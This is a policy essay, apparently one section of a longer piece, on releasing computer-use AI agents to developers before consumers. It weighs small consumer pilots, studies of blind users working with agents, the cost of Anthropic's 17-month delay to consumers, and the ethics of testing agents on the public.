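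Developers seem to use agents for different work than consumers would. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzed millions of interactions in Claude Code and on the company's public API. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that software engineering made up nearly half of the actions agents took through tools on the API. These figures cover every kind of agent, so the share for computer use alone could be quite different. Still, someone who wants help with family photos or a tax return is unlikely to resemble the average API customer.

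A developer testing an expense agent can use invented receipts and a test account, and she knows what the total should be. If the agent gets it wrong, she notices immediately and nobody loses money. A consumer uses real receipts and may not know the total until the agent works it out. Developer testing can therefore have a better safety record than consumer use, even if the agent makes just as many mistakes.

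An AI company could improve this evidence by counting results separately for each kind of task and asking developers whether they used real accounts. It might then find, for example, that it has plenty of evidence about web forms but very little about mailboxes.

### What a small consumer pilot adds

A pilot with 1,000 consumers who each run one task a day would produce 30,000 tasks in a month. If none caused a serious incident, the upper limit on the rate of serious incidents would be about 1 in 10,000 tasks. That isn't much lower than the limit from the developers' tasks, but it would apply to the tasks consumers choose.

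The AI company can also learn more from each task because it runs the app, as with Operator, and can see how people respond to confirmation requests. Its staff can ask participants what happened afterwards. Anthropic's standard zero-retention agreements don't cover consumer plans, so it is likely to keep more of the evidence.

A pilot also has sampling problems. For its Chrome extension, for example, Anthropic wanted testers whose computers weren't sensitive, which made the pilot safer but left out the people a failure could hurt most.

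Participants also choose which tasks to give an agent. For *Are We There Yet?* (2026), Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues asked eight blind people to use an agent on their own Windows computers for three weeks. In interviews afterwards, some said they had avoided tasks that involved banking, passwords or personal documents. Some also stopped requesting certain kinds of task after repeated failures, such as avoiding similar work in OneNote after the agent failed at advanced formatting in Word.

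A company that looked only at its logs would miss these decisions. It might see few errors with bank accounts because nobody trusted the agent with one. The agent's success rate could rise during the pilot without any improvement in the model if people stopped asking for tasks it did badly. Interviews are an easy way to find this out, and they work best with a group small enough to talk to.

### Who has to wait

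While an AI company gathers evidence from developers, firms with engineers can already benefit. Asteroid says it runs thousands of agents every week in healthcare software, much of which has no API. The employee with three receipts gets nothing from this unless her employer buys or builds an expense agent. Instead of waiting for the AI company's own product, some people in her position will install something like OpenClaw, which may be far less safe.

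Disabled people could gain more than most from an agent that operates a computer. Blind people, for example, usually use a screen reader, which speaks the contents of the screen or sends them to a braille display. They move mainly by keyboard, often one item at a time, through programs laid out for people who can see. An agent that finds the right button could save them a lot of work.

The evidence so far is mixed. The eight blind participants gave their agent 1,258 commands, mostly in office programs. The agent, which used OpenAI's GPT-5, completed 52.5% of them and made some progress on another third. It did best at simple changes, such as setting a new font size. Kodandaram and colleagues later ran the same commands with four other models, and none did better.

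Some of the failures would be especially hard for a blind user to detect. When one participant asked for custom margins in Word, the agent wrongly reported that the option didn't exist. In another case, it selected PDF as the format for a document but never pressed Save. A sighted person could notice these mistakes by glancing at the screen, but a blind person would have to search for the setting or the file, which is the work the agent was supposed to spare them.

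*A11y-CUA Dataset* (Gubbi Mohanbabu et al., 2026) found a related problem by testing Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 60 everyday tasks, first with normal controls and then under conditions closer to those of people who use a screen reader or magnifier.

| How Claude operated the computer | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Normal mouse and keyboard control | 47 of 60 |
| Keyboard only | 25 of 60 |
| With the screen magnified to 150% | 17 of 60 |

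If a blind person wants to hand over a whole task, the first row applies, because Claude can use the mouse. But agents still make enough mistakes that people need to follow their work and sometimes take over, which is difficult for someone who uses only a keyboard while the agent jumps between parts of the screen with a mouse. Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues note that current agents also give blind and low-vision users very little feedback they can use.

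An earlier consumer release would therefore not have helped blind people much unless the product was accessible. The blind participants could take part only because the researchers had built OLLA, a program that let participants give commands and review the agent's actions through a screen reader. Developer access is valuable here because it lets a small group of specialists build something that a large company has neglected. But in this case it helped eight people, and only while they had the program.

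People who can see the screen but have trouble using a mouse or keyboard may lose more by waiting, because they could watch an ordinary agent and stop it by voice or with a switch. This is a guess, since neither study included them as a group, but it is a reason not to treat all disabled users alike when estimating the harm from delay.

Late consumer feedback is a disadvantage even for people who aren't in a hurry. The blind participants often wanted the agent to explain a menu, tell them where they were or help when they got stuck, rather than finish the task. One said, "I may not want it to do the whole task for me." An AI company is unlikely to learn this from developers who automate insurance forms. By the time it hears from consumers, it may have spent a year or more building a product around complete automation.

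### How much of the 17 months was a cost

Anthropic released its Mac preview 17 months after its API beta. Starting with developers delayed consumer access by the full 17 months only if Anthropic could have offered consumers a comparable product when the beta launched.

Anthropic's 2024 model was slow and error-prone at controlling a computer, as the company acknowledged, and a consumer version would have failed at most of what people asked it to do. Anthropic also had to build the desktop app's safeguards, which would have taken time even without an API release.

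Anthropic gave consumers computer control while the API tool was still in beta. During the 17-month wait, some consumers could use Operator or Claude's Chrome extension for tasks on websites. They mainly lacked help with desktop programs and local files.

How long the developer stage delayed consumers depends on when Anthropic would have released an acceptable desktop app without it. If that date was September 2025, consumers lost six months by waiting until March 2026. But if developers' reports helped Anthropic fix problems faster, the app might otherwise have arrived after March, so the developer stage may have saved consumers time. Anthropic didn't say in its launch posts when it first had a version it considered good enough, so any exact figure would be a guess.

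Waiting six months probably meant filling in a few more forms for most people with an expense claim, but even that delay could matter a great deal to someone who struggles to use a computer at all.

### Testing on the public

Releasing sooner would reduce what people lose by waiting, but it would expose the public to more of the risk of testing. A subscriber may pay for an agent and then lose files to a fault that the company could have found with another month of work. People who never agreed to the test can be harmed too. If the expense agent emails an employee's bank statements to a client, that employee has at least seen a warning about the product, but a colleague whose details appear in the same email has not.

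AI companies can reply that laboratory tests don't reproduce real conditions. Before OpenAI released Operator, it recruited outside testers in 20 countries. Because the agent had access to the live internet, OpenAI told them to avoid tasks that could cause real harm, and some built mock websites and emails for their attacks. OpenAI concluded that the testers' findings "may not fully capture the worst-case real-world risks" and gave this as a reason to begin with a small group of users.

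Like Anthropic's reasons for its Mac preview, this reply is stronger for problems nobody has thought to test, such as those on an unusual expense website, than for known attacks. It also doesn't justify making paying customers the first people to test an agent under real conditions.

The study of blind users offers an alternative. A university ethics board approved it, and the participants knew what data the researchers would collect and could skip any task or leave. They still used their own computers for their own work, so the study included many conditions that are absent in a laboratory. An AI company could run a larger version with several hundred paid participants, back up their files first and agree to compensate them for any losses.

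Such a study would find common problems but not rare ones. If all 1,258 commands had passed without a serious incident, the true rate could still have been about 1 in 420. A company can collect millions of tasks only from a much wider release, so someone outside the company will be the first to encounter the rarest faults. Starting with developers doesn't avoid this, because developers' customers may also be using unfinished software and depend on the developer to tell them so.
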